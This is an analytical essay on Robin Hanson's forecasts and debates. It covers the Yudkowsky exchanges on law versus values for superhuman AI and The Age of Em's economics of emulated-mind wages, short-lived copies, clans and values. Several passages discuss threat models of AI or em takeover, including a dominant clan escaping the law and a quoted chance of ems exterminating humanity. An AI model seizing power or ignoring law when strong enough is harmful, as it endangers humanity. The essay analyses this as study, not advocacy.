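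Hanson set out his view of inheritance in "Two Visions of Heritage", a post of 9 December 2008. He held that the past hands on a stock of innovations built up in cells, minds and economies, with beliefs and values embedded in them. He expected this stock to keep growing and its values to keep changing, and thought people alive at the time could contribute mostly by adding to it and avoiding disasters. Some of them, he thought, might survive at the margins of that future world on a tiny share of its income. He contrasted this with what he took to be Yudkowsky's vision, in which a small team builds an AI that takes over, and the future depends on what the team has made it love.

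Yudkowsky rejected this account of his views. He asked which changes in values Hanson would regard as a disaster, and what good things he expected the future to contain if almost nobody in it cared about them. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, a future whose inhabitants share few of your values will probably contain little that you value, even if it is rich and peaceful. For Hanson, the main things to avoid are the destruction of what people have accumulated and a winner who takes everything.

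### Law before values

Hanson developed his side in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post written after he asked his students what kind of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak, short-lived robots of low status. At a workshop following that year's Singularity Summit, some two dozen experts were mostly willing to accept powerful robots but agreed that it was very important for the robots to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were wrong.

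He asks the reader to imagine having to move to another country. Few people would choose one because its citizens were short and stupid, or because of how they answered a survey of values. They would want friends there, work that used their skills, low prices and protection from theft and violence. By the same reasoning, immigrants should be capable and law-abiding. Other people's tastes matter a little. Someone who likes your favourite hiking trail makes it more crowded, while someone who likes the same food makes it easier to buy. But if people mainly get what they want through voluntary trade, he argues, you needn't care much what they want.

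Hanson compares robots much more capable than humans to the inhabitants of a country where you plan to retire. You have no skills to offer them, so you need them to respect your property. He thinks they will if they keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, because breaking it would then threaten their own arrangements. Humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income" and watch.

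One writer on LessWrong replied in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* that Hanson was comparing law with the wrong thing, because Yudkowsky's camp wanted AIs that cared whether humans got what they wanted, not AIs that merely shared human tastes. On this view, trading with the world economy is good, but it would be far better if the economy wanted above all to please you.

The writer nevertheless expected law to matter more than values in practice, because people can't easily check a superior intelligence's values. It is already hard to find out whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, and virtually impossible to tell whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values, so people control organisations with rules. This reasoning assumes that the rest of humanity still has a say. If the first powerful AI took control almost at once, only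 its programmers could shape it, and its values might matter most. The writer's conclusion therefore depends on the speed of the takeoff, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

In 2010 Hanson made the same case against Chalmers, who had warned that even an AI indifferent to human existence could be a disaster. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson went through the standard reasons for fearing foreigners. People inherit a fear of strangers, which he said explains the fear of robots but doesn't justify it. Richer foreigners might outbid them for scarce things such as sea views, but this problem gets worse as the foreigners become more similar to them. Foreigners might also make war or steal, but societies have reduced war and theft more through commitments and monitoring than through sympathy. He did not deny that values matter, but he thought worrying about them distracted people from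 more useful precautions. He advised people to live among robots and to have the same institutions settle disputes among humans, among robots and between the two.

Hanson gives the example of horses, most of which could not earn their keep once cars arrived. He thinks humans can do better, because modest savings and secure property rights would support many descendants. Shulman and Yudkowsky had disputed whether those rights would be secure. Law might well protect a retired minority if no faction were strong enough to do without it, but Hanson's posts give little reason to think a dominant faction would keep obeying it.

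### The present as a dream

Hanson didn't think future people needed to share his generation's values, partly because he thought those values were unusual. *This is the Dream Time* (2009) borrows the Aboriginal idea of a sacred time that established a society's values and laws. Hanson thinks distant descendants will look back on the present as a brief, strange period in which false beliefs and badly adapted values changed the course of history.

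Hanson calculates that if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, which seems impossible with the roughly 10^70 atoms within reach in the galaxy. He then applies the 1994 selection argument to all distant descendants. He concludes that, unless strong central controls prevent it, they will live much as hunter-gatherers did, near subsistence, in scattered cultures that change slowly, and with behaviour that suits their circumstances.

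Hanson gives several reasons why people today are so badly adapted. Rapid change makes almost anything seem possible to them, and wealth protects them from their mistakes. In good times, people spend more on signalling, or showing off qualities such as loyalty or care. He thinks people pay for doctors largely to show that they care. People also rely more now on abstract thinking, which evolved more to impress others than to get things right. Professional storytellers, advertisers and musicians are far more persuasive than anyone in an ancestral tribe was. He expects descendants to shake their heads at how few children rich people had.

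The post conflates false beliefs with non-adaptive values. A clear-headed person would give up a false belief. But a value is non-adaptive if it leaves people with fewer descendants, which doesn't make it a mistake. A couple who want two children and a lot of free time may understand their situation perfectly. Selection would remove their preference, but that doesn't make it a delusion or mean that the future will be better without it.

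Hanson also writes that these descendants will be "basically happy", but gives no argument for it there. He says that a few choices about global coordination, made now under these delusions, may permanently change what descendants can do, for good or ill. He imagines future tragedies about people who foresaw the slow, stable ages to come, were horrified, and tried in vain to prevent them.

In 2024, Hanson wrote in *Dreamtime Drift* that the subject of delusions had distracted him. He had noticed that selection on human cultures had weakened, but had not thought much about how painful it might be to return to adaptive behaviour.

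### Clans that act as one

By 2010, Shulman had turned his comments on loyal copies into the paper on *superorganisms*, his word for groups of ems whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Hanson's objection that such clans would innovate less concerns their success in the market, but Shulman also worries that their capacities and internal coordination could concentrate power. An ordinary dictator has to fear his generals and pay people to watch them. A clan that regularly restores its members to a tested state would have much less to fear from them, so it could grow without splitting into factions.

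This undermines the argument that law would protect humans. Hanson's robots obey the law because each needs protection from the others. That reason would hold in a world with thousands of clans of similar strength, but if one clan could defeat all the others together, it would no longer need the law. The size of clans therefore matters as much as the values of their members. This is a pressing issue for Hanson's own forecast because he expects the copies of a small number of people to do most of the work.

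### Competition without anything worth having

Bostrom feared that descendants might lose what makes life worth living even if nobody seized power. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he argued that evolution has no built-in tendency to produce lives that people would consider worthwhile. Humans enjoy play, art, humour, love and conversation because these things, or the capacities behind them, helped their ancestors to reproduce. In a different environment, beings that did nothing but repetitive work might outcompete those that spent time on anything else.

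He also imagined uploaded minds that gradually replaced their own mental functions with better standard modules bought from specialists. Each replacement would make sense commercially, but eventually there might be no conscious person left. In the chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) on outcomes with many competing powers, he called such a civilisation, with technological marvels but nobody to enjoy them, a "Disneyland without children". In 2004 he had proposed global coordination to change which kinds of life succeed, because a group that protected its way of life alone would fall behind those that didn't.

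Replacing minds with modules is less of a threat to ems than to whatever follows them, because nobody in Hanson's scenario can take an em's mind apart. Endless work is a danger for ems themselves. Hanson's 1994 essay allows ems to keep any friendship, rest or play that makes them more productive, so he and Bostrom agree that selection would favor whatever raises productivity. They disagree about how much of human life would do so, which depends on what kind of person does the best work for the least pay.

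## The 2016 book on wages, clans and short-lived copies

Hanson argued in 1994 that a few willing people could push wages down by copying themselves. In *The Age of Em*, he expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting, powering and cooling an em's hardware once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs as ems and engineers have found 1,000 useful mind tweaks. The long hours and the brief lives of most copies follow from these low wages, or from the cheap copying that causes them.

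### What sets an em's wage

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from when he was still writing the book, Hanson divides the wage for each type of job into three parts. In symbols,

w = h + T/N + p

where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training one em for the job, N is the number of trained copies, and p is whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job.

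Copying makes training a tiny part of the cost of labor. In a made-up example, if training a surgeon costs $1 million and a million copies each work for 100 days, training adds one cent to the cost of a day's work.

Competition between clans keeps the extra pay, p, small. Suppose an em's hardware and power cost $10 a day, hospitals would pay up to $1,000 a day for a surgeon, and only one clan knows how to operate. That clan can charge nearly $1,000. If a second, equally good clan learns surgery, either could supply every surgeon the hospitals want. Whichever asks for less gets all the work, so they undercut each other until the price is close to $10. If the second clan instead takes 25% longer over each operation, it needs $12.50 to do the same work, and the better clan can charge just under that. An em's extra pay therefore depends on how much better it is than its closest competitor. It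 hardly matters how rare its talent is among humans, because anyone can have as many copies of the talented person as they will pay for.

Hanson needs only two good candidates for each kind of job, and 1,000 scans with 1,000 tweaks each already allow a million combinations. He also expects most of today's pay differences to disappear, in a passage Caplan reprints in Bet On It's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. If employers today hire fewer lawyers than janitors because lawyers cost more, em employers will hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, since they can get either for about the same wage.

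A factor of four is a wide range. The Bayesian Investor review asked whether ems would earn 50% more than subsistence or 1% more, and a commenter, apparently Hanson, guessed that 10% was typical. That guess is compatible with the factor of four, because an em who works 12 hours out of every 24 has to earn two hours' running costs in each hour of work. Its hourly pay can therefore be more than double the hourly cost of its hardware while it saves almost nothing.

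Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a more recent argument about artificial intelligence, starts from a standard equation for output, Y = AL^aK^b, where L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is aAL^(a−1)K^b. In this equation, more labour lowers the wage only if capital and technology don't grow enough to offset it. Suppose a is two-thirds and b is one-third. If labour grows a thousandfold while capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls to a tenth of what it was. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage doesn't change.

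Cheap copying therefore lowers wages only if labour grows faster than the things that labour works with, or if technology fails to make up the difference. Hanson expects this because factories make em labour, so firms will keep adding ems until one more em earns only what it costs to run. But he also expects wages to take a larger share of world income, and in the formula labour's share is always a, however many workers there are. He must think that ems can replace other equipment more easily than the formula allows. *Variations*, the book's chapter on how the scenario might change, describes such a shift. As computing gets cheaper, workplaces use more em minds and parallel computers and fewer other tools. Em wages fall along with the cost of computing, and the number of ems, weighted by speed, grows even faster than the economy.

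### A thousand clans

Because two competitors per job are enough, there is also little work for the third-best or the thousandth-best. Human employers hire mediocre workers because the good ones are busy, but no em is ever too busy, since another copy can take the job. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson said that if ten billion humans were available for scanning, the em economy would use only the few hundred most productive. In the book, the 1,000 most productive clans earn most of the wages. That would be one in every ten million of those humans, and Hanson compares ems to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

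Hanson does not expect a single clan to take everything, because jobs differ and work teams do better with a mix of information and styles of thinking. Clans that are already common have an advantage over newcomers because people already know what their members are like. Scott Alexander, in his review at Slate Star Codex, imagines an em looking up how often members of another clan accept a date from members of his own. Employers could keep similar records, and Hanson expects the large clans to discriminate against less familiar ones. In *Variations* he describes the top clans slowly gaining a larger share of jobs and capital, partly because employers learn which clans are best at which jobs and partly through luck.

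Members of a clan trust each other more than families or identical twins do, according to Hanson, so the clan would invest, borrow, accept legal liability and bargain over pay on their behalf. This fits poorly with the argument about wages, which assumes that ems have not organised to avoid competing. A thousand clans that know each other well and each bargain as a unit seem well placed to organise. If only two clans do a certain job well, they can raise its wage by agreeing between themselves.

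The threat of newcomers limits such agreements. If a clan holds out for high pay, somebody can profit by scanning, training and copying another person, with billions to choose from. That threat is strongest while the clans are young. A newcomer would find it much harder to compete after the clans have gained centuries of experience and most of the capital, and everyone has learned to prefer them. Hanson's wage forecast is therefore more secure for the early em era than for its end.

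### Why most copies last a day or less

Every em starts with a human brain that needs sleep and rest. Since an hour of experience costs about the same at any speed, an em that lives a normal day uses 24 hours of hardware. If it works for eight of those hours, each hour of work needs three hours of hardware, and if it works for 12, each needs two. A spur copied from a rested em at the start of the working day and ended when the day is over does nothing but work, so each hour of work needs only one. Hanson's estimate that spurs save "a factor of two or three" comes from this difference.

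Somebody also has to pay to run the rested em, which Alexander calls the trunk. If the trunk never works and makes N spurs each morning, each of which works for 12 hours, the hardware runs for 24 + 12N hours to give 12N hours of work. Each hour of work therefore takes 1 + 2/N hours of hardware time, compared with two hours for an ordinary em who works 12 hours a day. With one spur a day the figure is three, with two spurs it is two, with ten it is 1.2, and with a thousand it is 1.002. So spurs save hardware only when an employer wants more than two copies of the same prepared worker each day, which cheap copying encourages. In a market where customers leave over a price difference of a few percent, a firm that paid double for its labour would not last.

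Alexander gives two examples of how this might work. In the first, a surgeon sleeps for one night, and the hospital saves a copy in the morning. When a working copy gets tired, it finishes its operation and the hospital deletes it. A fresh copy from that same morning does the next operation, so the surgeon never has to sleep again. In the second, a trunk em spends every day on holiday. Every morning its employer makes a thousand copies, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of constant holidays and goes cheerfully to work.

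The memories are accurate, but they can mislead an outsider about what em lives are like. In that example, the copies work 24,000 hours for every 24 hours the trunk spends on holiday, so leisure makes up about a tenth of one percent of all hours experienced, though every worker remembers plenty of rest. Any judgment of how well ems live therefore depends heavily on whether it is based on what they remember or what they are living through.

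Hanson estimates that many spurs would last about an hour, based on research into fatigue. Mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by about 6%, which takes six minutes of rest to recover. Ending the spur after an hour avoids the cost of that break.

When a worker is ended, what it has learned is also lost. This matters little for a surgeon who never sees the same patient twice, but it is a serious loss in a job where each day builds on the last. In Hanson's account, some ems therefore have long careers, and employers copy new spurs from them. He also has employers copy whole teams at once, so that the spurs already know their colleagues. Employers get the saving only from ems who don't regard the end of a spur as a death.

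### Growth, speed and old age

Today's economy doubles about every fifteen years. Hanson estimates that an em economy would double every few weeks to a month. He bases this partly on how long factories and machine shops now take to make their own mass in machines, since em factories would turn out workers as quickly as equipment. He also extrapolates from the jumps in growth from foraging to farming and from farming to industry to predict that the economy of the next era will double in less than a month and that the era will last a year or two.

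Caplan called monthly doubling "a claim with a near-zero prior probability", as Hanson reports in the post *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. The historical pattern is weak evidence for it because it rests on only three eras. The factory argument is better, since it gives a reason why labour would stop limiting growth. But mines, power stations and cooling pipes would have to multiply as quickly as machine shops, and the slowest would limit growth. Fast minds alone would not be enough, and Hanson himself says running ems faster than humans should not raise growth much.

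Hanson derives an em's typical speed from the economy's growth rate. He thinks that minds, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, become inflexible with age, and that an em could work for perhaps a subjective century before younger ones outcompeted it. Ems want to finish a career before the economy changes so much that their skills are out of date. A century is 1,200 months, so an em has to run about a thousand times faster than a human to fit a career into the month the economy takes to double.

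Faster ems would need to live closer together, because ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if signals between them take less time than their reactions. A signal at the speed of light takes about a tenth of a millisecond to travel 15 kilometres and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to an em running a thousand times faster than a human. Hanson thinks his estimate of the typical speed is right to within a factor of four, and that speeds might slowly decline as cities spread.

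Most ems would also be old. An employer who can copy a worker at any point in her career will choose the point when she is most productive, which Hanson usually puts at a subjective age of 50 or more. The age varies by job. Alexander quotes the book's figures for artists who develop their work by experiment, whose best years are roughly 46 to 52 for painters and 45 to 63 for film directors. Artists who work from a single bold idea peak much younger, at 24 to 34 for painters and 27 to 43 for directors.

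Ems past their best can retire by slowing down. In Alexander's example, it costs $100 a year to run an em at human speed, and a retiree has saved $10. At a thousandth of human speed it needs only ten cents a year, which its savings cover at 1% interest. It can live like this indefinitely, experiencing about one week every twenty years. Hanson says the main threats to such a retirement are low interest rates and social upheavals such as wars and revolutions. Upheaval is a serious threat because, if the em era lasts a year or two, a retiree at that speed will experience only about 9 to 18 hours of it. Nearly all of its retirement would take place in whatever society comes next, and Hanson told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that he does not know what that would be.

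### What happens to everyone else

Hanson says that all ordinary humans would quickly have to retire, so they would have no wages. Ems are so similar to humans that an em who is better at some jobs is probably better at almost all of them. Factories can make more ems whenever employers want them, and a human can't live on what an em earns. People often expect humans and machines to share work, each doing what it does best, and Hanson agreed in the MIT interview that this is plausible when the two are very different.

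As Hanson had argued in 1994, humans could still live well if they owned things such as stocks, land or patents. He expects humans to be rich as a group, though their share of the total would slowly fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans start out owning everything, the economy doubles every four weeks, and human wealth doubles every five. After a year humans are about 1,350 times richer and own about a sixth of the world's wealth. Caplan, who thinks humans would do better than Hanson expects, agrees that they could remain rich while the machines lived at subsistence.

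People who own nothing but their ability to work could fare worse than that average suggests. Hanson told io9 that they might or might not receive charity from other humans, and that em charity might mostly consist of offers to become an em. He advises people to spread their savings across assets or buy insurance well in advance, because the change could take as little as five years once it starts.

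It is less certain that the owners would keep their wealth. Hanson compares them to retired people today, whom younger people rarely kill or rob, and expects ems to feel gratitude towards humans but not respect. After Hanson debated Caplan in October 2016, Caplan reported at Econlib that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson replied in the comments that he had meant at most 30%. That limit allows for a much smaller estimate, but it makes his comparison with retired people less reassuring.

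### Why slavery might not pay

Hanson argues that owners would gain little by enslaving the first ems, though some readers assumed they would do so. In the Overcoming Bias post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, he quotes the economist Paul Krugman's remark that there is no point in enslaving someone unless a free worker would cost you much more than a slave's food and shelter. By Krugman's account, serfdom had withered away in crowded Europe by 1300, when wages were near subsistence. It grew in Russia in the sixteenth century, after gunpowder had opened up the steppe and made land plentiful and labour scarce. If an em costs $10 a year to run and earns $11, its owner gains at most $1 and has to spend some of that on guards. The gain is smaller still with spurs, because a free spur already spends its whole life working.

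This is one of Hanson's arguments against a minimum wage for ems, because a higher legal wage makes secret slaves more profitable.

By the same reasoning, slavery would be most tempting at the beginning, when there are few ems, hardware is already cheap and wages are still high. Caplan's argument at Econlib was about this period. Humans would at first decide whom to copy and how the copies lived, and could choose docile people. He thought that if you can choose docile workers, the only selfish reason not to treat them as slaves is that you don't know how much they can do. With ems, you could find out by making a few dozen copies, threatening them with death if they fail and seeing what they achieve. You could then demand the same from every other copy.

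Before Caplan made this argument, Hanson had reviewed the research on slavery in *The Future of Slavery*. He concluded that threats of pain suit simple work that is easy to watch, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Complex jobs depend on judgement and willingness, so owners gave skilled and domestic slaves more freedom and sometimes let them earn enough to buy themselves out. If an employer wants to be repaid for creating an em, a debt can usually achieve this without destroying the em's motivation. He concedes that slavery would probably be more efficient in some jobs, and that if the law allowed it, copies of a single enslaved em could fill all those jobs.

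Hanson's history is less reliable than his economics. The blogger Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, wrote that some of the statements in this review were wrong. One doubtful claim is that slaves made up about 10% of the population in the American South. In 1860 they made up about a third. This does not affect the point about complex jobs, but it weakens Hanson's suggestion that slavery has usually been marginal.

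Once wages are near subsistence, the dispute is over whether fear makes ems more productive. A 10% gain in productivity would be worth as much to an owner as the whole margin that Hanson thinks ems typically earn, while a 10% loss would make slavery unprofitable. Hanson has better evidence, since he could cite research on what makes modern workers productive, and none of it pointed to terrified or robotic ones. But nobody has been able to run Caplan's experiment on copies of the same worker.

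Hanson answered Caplan's argument in *Caplan Debate Status*. He repeated that the first scans would destroy the brain, so unless somebody kills people for their brains, the first ems will come from volunteers who expect decent treatment. The need for volunteers protects successful adults more than other people. In *The Future of Slavery* he expects destructive scans of "the most promising young children" to follow soon afterwards, and children can't volunteer as adults can.

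### Where the forecast could fail

Destructive scanning also affects whether enough people would enter the market. Hanson needs only a few willing people, but at first they must come from the most productive people alive, near the peak of their careers, and they would have to give up their biological brains to an untested process. If nearly all of them refuse, the best em in each trade will face a much weaker competitor and can charge far more than its running costs. Wages in many jobs could therefore stay high until Hanson's figure of 1,000 scans is reached.

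Laws that limit copying would break the chain more directly. Hanson replied in 1994 that governments could not enforce them without intrusive surveillance and worldwide agreement. Like Shulman, he also expects regions that adopt ems early to outgrow the rest. An em economy that begins as a thousandth of the world's and doubles monthly would match the rest of the world in about ten months if the rest stood still. If it doubled every five years, it would need about fifty years, and other governments would have time to respond with treaties, tariffs or force. The case against regulation therefore depends on the growth rate, one of his most disputed estimates.

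Hanson assumes weak regulation partly because it is easier to analyse, which is no reason to believe it will happen. He also predicts that regions whose rules held them back would lose out to competitors, but regions could still have rules that make them richer, such as better systems for rewarding innovation. He expects many places to eventually regulate many things.

Hanson briefly considers other departures from the main scenario, including stronger global governance, many more viable clans, weaker computer security and faster progress in AI software. With many more viable clans, the copies of a thousand people would no longer dominate the economy, but wages would still fall because wage agreements would be harder to keep. Weaker security would make mind theft easier, and a thief who pays nothing for training could undercut honest employers.

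Faster progress in software would do the most damage to Hanson's scenario. Em wages stop falling near the cost of em hardware because no em can work for less than it costs to run. If a program could do the same job on a tenth of the hardware, it would cost less than the em, and employers would have no reason to run the em. Hanson told io9 that veteran AI researchers typically thought their fields had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. This slow pace was his main reason for thinking employers would need ems at all, and the length of the em era depends on it.

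## The 2016 book on what emulated minds would value

The introduction to *The Age of Em* lists several dozen ways in which ems would probably differ from people today. For example, they would be more religious, patient, law-abiding and nostalgic, and less neurotic, less sexual and less afraid of death. Hanson expects almost all ems to stay near the range of human variation, so an em city would contain familiar kinds of people, but in different proportions than today.

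### Where the values come from

Hanson relies mainly on three mechanisms, one of which is selection. Employers copy whoever does the best work for the money, and the copies also have the rest of that person's character. Hanson looked for studies of how productive workers differ from other people, and concludes that ems would tend to be married, religious, smart, gritty, mindful, extraverted, conscientious, agreeable, emotionally stable and early to rise. He says on Overcoming Bias that he used "many dozens" of articles on such correlations. These traits needn't suit life as an em, as long as they are more common among good workers.

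Hanson also thinks people's attitudes change with their wealth, so the same person would come to value different things when living near subsistence.

The last mechanism is mind tweaks. Hanson doubts that engineers could remove a major human capacity without damaging the rest. He thinks they could more easily change the size of a brain region or weaken an inclination, such as the desire for art, sex or children. Scott Alexander feared that competition would push such alterations much further. Hanson expects the most entrenched features of the mind to last longest, including those that support social life and those humans share with other mammals.

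Age would also affect ems' values, since most ems would be copies of people past 50. Hanson expects older minds to be more trusting, agreeable and conscientious, and to lie less. He also expects them to be more open to new experience, whereas poverty would make ems less open, because he associates openness with people who feel rich and safe.

### Foragers and farmers

The claim about poverty comes from a theory Hanson began developing on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2010. For most of human existence, people hunted and gathered in bands of roughly 20 to 50. In a 2017 post, he borrows the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's idea of a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which the whole band used talk and weapons to keep its strongest members in line. Everyone had to share food, and the band punished anyone who gave orders, bragged or formed a faction. People who felt safe in such a group became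 playful, made more varied music and tolerated more dissent. When famine or enemies threatened, people relied on strength, property and personal allies, and demanded more loyalty and conformity.

Farming brought villages of roughly 500 to 2,000 people, too many to settle everything by talking. It also brought more war and disease, longer hours, ownership of goods and spouses, and more social hierarchy. In "Fear Made Farmers", a 2010 post that appears in Arjun Panickssery's *Our Past*, Hanson writes that farming required huge changes in behaviour, most of them unnatural to foragers, and that greater self-control seems to have been key to the transition.

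Hanson argues that as industry made people richer, they moved back towards forager attitudes, because the social pressure to act like a farmer works best on the poor. His main exceptions are schools and workplaces, which still rank people and order them about. He thinks industrial wealth requires this. In the Overcoming Bias post *Forage vs Farm Future*, he applies the theory to ems, suggesting that farmer-style stoicism, self-sacrifice and self-control might help them accept an efficient way of life, and that their low incomes would give fear-based rules more force.

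Hanson's main evidence is a pattern in the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about family, religion, work and politics. He thinks the contrast between foragers and farmers matches the survey's division between rich and poor countries fairly well. Bryan Caplan objected at Econlib that the correlation between income and conservatism is close to zero. He said richer people and societies are more socially liberal but more economically conservative. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that he had cited studies of the culture and wealth of nations and had explained what kind of conservatism he meant.

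They may both be right. The average person in a poor country can be much more traditional than the average person in a rich one even if rich and poor people within each country give similar answers. Hanson's 2017 post suggests this might happen because people tend to change their attitudes together as their environment becomes richer and safer, though some do so sooner than others. On this view, an individual's income affects their attitudes less than the conditions everyone shares.

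But the theory's prediction for ems is unclear. Rich countries are usually also safe, so it is hard to tell from comparing countries whether wealth or safety changes people's attitudes. Ems, by contrast, would earn little but live in comfort, and they would be better protected than humans from accidents and assault. If attitudes depend on safety, much of the expected return to farmer values might not happen. Ems would still have things to fear, such as mind theft and losing their work to a competitor, but Hanson has no data on whether these fears affect people as famine and war do.

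The evidence also comes mostly from countries that were getting richer. It doesn't show that people who grew up rich would return to their great-grandparents' values if they became poor, and the first ems would remember growing up as humans in the industrial era. In the Overcoming Bias post *How Culturally Plastic?*, Hanson notes that critics could once have doubted that foragers would ever accept marriage, property, war and inequality. He adds that a farmer a thousand years ago might have doubted that most people would ever vote, have little religion and spend fifteen years in school. Culture can clearly change that much, but he thinks foragers had tens of thousands of years to become farmers, while the em era might last one or two thousand subjective years.

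### Work

Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours in each subjective day and to "love their jobs". Poverty alone could explain the long hours. As evidence that humans can live this way, he notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week from around 1820 to 1850. That is about 12 hours a day, six days a week, so ordinary people have already worked as much as Hanson expects ems to, but these figures don't show that they enjoyed it.

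The claim that ems would love their work depends on selection. Some people today work very long hours without needing the money, and employers who could copy anyone would have good reason to copy them. Given the hardware costs in the wage argument, an em who works 12 hours a day costs a third less per hour of work than one who works eight.

Selection for people who prefer work to leisure all year round is weak among ems who mainly serve as originals for spurs. Employers want the spurs to work hard, but when an original sends out a thousand of them each morning, its own leisure adds almost nothing to the cost of their labour. This selection would therefore fall mostly on the minority of ems who have long careers and learn on the job. Hanson expects ems at their most productive age to remember hard work in their youth and more leisure recently.

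### Clan and team

Hanson expects ems to be loyal to their clans because copies share a past and because clans have reasons to encourage loyalty. Selection and poverty contribute little to it. A clan would be legally liable for its members, so it would regulate their behaviour to protect its reputation. It might also coach them through a voice in their heads, using statistics from the lives of similar copies.

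Caplan's *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, reprints some of the book's discussion of clans. A member of a large clan knows it may have billions of "super-twins" to ask for help, so it might feel like an expatriate among other clans. Ems who make a plan and split into copies to carry it out would probably feel like one person, while copies who openly disagree would feel more like separate people. Clans may therefore discourage open disagreement and emphasise a shared mental style and early memories over recent opinions. Hanson also thinks clans would bond better if their members avoided meeting face to face.

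In 1994 Hanson expected an em with a million copies to try hard to be different from them. The book allows for both tendencies. Ems would feel secure in their clan identity, so they would put more effort into identifying with a particular job and team. Employers would copy whole teams, whose members would mostly socialise with each other and end or retire together. Teammates might read the surface of each other's minds.

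Hanson's evidence for clan loyalty is mostly analogy with families and identical twins, since nobody has ever had thousands of copies of themselves. Some of the loyalty might be caution, because ems would agree to enter occasional simulations that they couldn't tell from reality. An em in an unusual situation would therefore suspect a test and behave well. Hanson thinks favouritism within clans would be a bigger problem than favouritism within families is now, and that ems would need strong policies against it.

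### The end of a copy

In The Age of Em, ems deciding whether to end a spur ask "Do I want to remember this?" where a human might ask whether to die. Ems would fear the end of their own copy much less than humans fear death. Similarly, instead of trying to cure an em of depression or lovesickness, they might replace it with a copy saved before the problem began.

Selection supports this prediction more directly than most of the others. Spurs make labour so much cheaper that if a clan saw every ended spur as a death and refused to make any, it would lose most of its work to clans that didn't mind. This argument requires only that enough capable people accept the end of a spur, not that productivity correlates with some other trait.

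Hanson suggested in 2010 that religious ems might find it easier to accept deletion when more efficient versions replaced them. A reader replied that religious people accept death less readily than is commonly assumed and might worry about damnation. Hanson cited no data on this. But if employers can choose people who accept the end of a spur, those people don't need to be religious.

Someone who approves of making spurs might not still approve after finding out that they *are* the spur. To the original, ending a spur loses an hour of memories. The spur may see it differently in its last minute, since the only em who carries on never had that hour. Hanson expects most ems to remember agreeing to the purpose they exist for, to feel grateful, and to accept their place. A clan could also run some spurs to the end of their tasks to learn how other copies would probably behave. Spurs that objected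 could retire to a very slow speed at little cost.

Steven Poole, who reviewed the book for the Guardian, doubted that people would accept uploading. The Overcoming Bias post *Guardian on Age of Em* quotes him as saying that if someone announced they would upload his consciousness into a robot and then destroy his body, he would take it as a threat of murder. The first ems would have human minds, so they might react the same way, and many of the changes Hanson predicts would then not happen. Hanson replied that out of billions of people, only a few have to agree to destructive scanning, and that if only a few did, each would earn trillions.

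That is a good answer, partly because destructive scanning affects who becomes an em. People who think such scanning is murder won't become ems unless somebody scans them against their will. Many volunteers will believe that a copy can continue their life, and someone who believes that is unlikely to be troubled when a spur ends while other copies carry on. Some volunteers may not believe it, such as dying people who think they have nothing to lose.

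Hanson's answer does leave fewer people to choose from. If one person in a thousand would agree to a destructive scan, a population of ten billion would supply ten million volunteers. The best thousand would then be the top one in ten thousand volunteers, instead of the top one in ten million people, but they would still be exceptional workers. Poole's objection would be stronger if the most talented people were much less willing than others, which is possible because they would be giving up better lives.

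### Religion, honour and hierarchy

Hanson expects ems to value honour, order, hierarchy and religion more than people in rich countries do now, and sharing, consensus, travel and variety less. He thinks they would reverse the recent trend away from religion and open ritual, and might sing in groups more. Existing religions could continue, but they would have to clarify their doctrines on death and on the sins of copies. For instance, if an em steals something and is then copied, a church would have to decide whether both copies need forgiveness.

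The argument that ems would value honour and hierarchy rests mainly on their poverty. Differences in speed would also support hierarchy, because faster ems would have higher status, bosses would run faster than other workers, and speeds would clump into distinct classes. Hanson thinks strong rulers would be easier to sustain because they could run faster than everyone else and put their own spurs in positions of trust. Em society might therefore be hierarchical even if most ems disliked hierarchy. Whether they came to approve of it would depend on whether the forager and farmer account is right.

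Both poverty and selection suggest that ems would be religious, since Hanson also lists religion among the traits of productive people. But the two kinds of evidence can conflict. In an invented world with two countries of equal size, 90% of people in the poor country are religious and 30% in the rich one. Nearly all the most productive workers come from the rich country, because it has better schools and firms. Religious people there are twice as likely as others to be among those workers. About 46% of the people employers choose to copy would then be religious, which is more than the 30% in the rich country but less than the 60% in the whole world. So if selection works within rich countries, ems would be more religious than most of Hanson's readers but not necessarily more religious than humanity.

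### Sex

Hanson expects ems' attitudes to sex to stay closer to those of foragers. He had already suggested in 2010 that ems could adopt farmer-style self-control without "farmer specifics like love of land or sexual monogamy". Ems don't need sex to reproduce, so sex would be more a matter of individual choice. Some might suppress their desires altogether, which he compares to being a eunuch. He expects most would still want sex and lasting romance, and older copies of two ems could arrange a match between their younger copies.

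Employers might want more male emulated workers than female ones, or the reverse. Hanson thinks this imbalance could encourage asexuality, homosexuality or changes of sex. Alternatively, workers of the sex in less demand could run more slowly, which costs less, and speed up to meet faster partners.

Hanson thinks engineers could weaken ems' desire for sex, so mind tweaks matter more to sex than to any other part of his forecast. He describes ems as both less sexual than people today and permissive. These traits are compatible, since someone with little interest in sex may not care what other people do.

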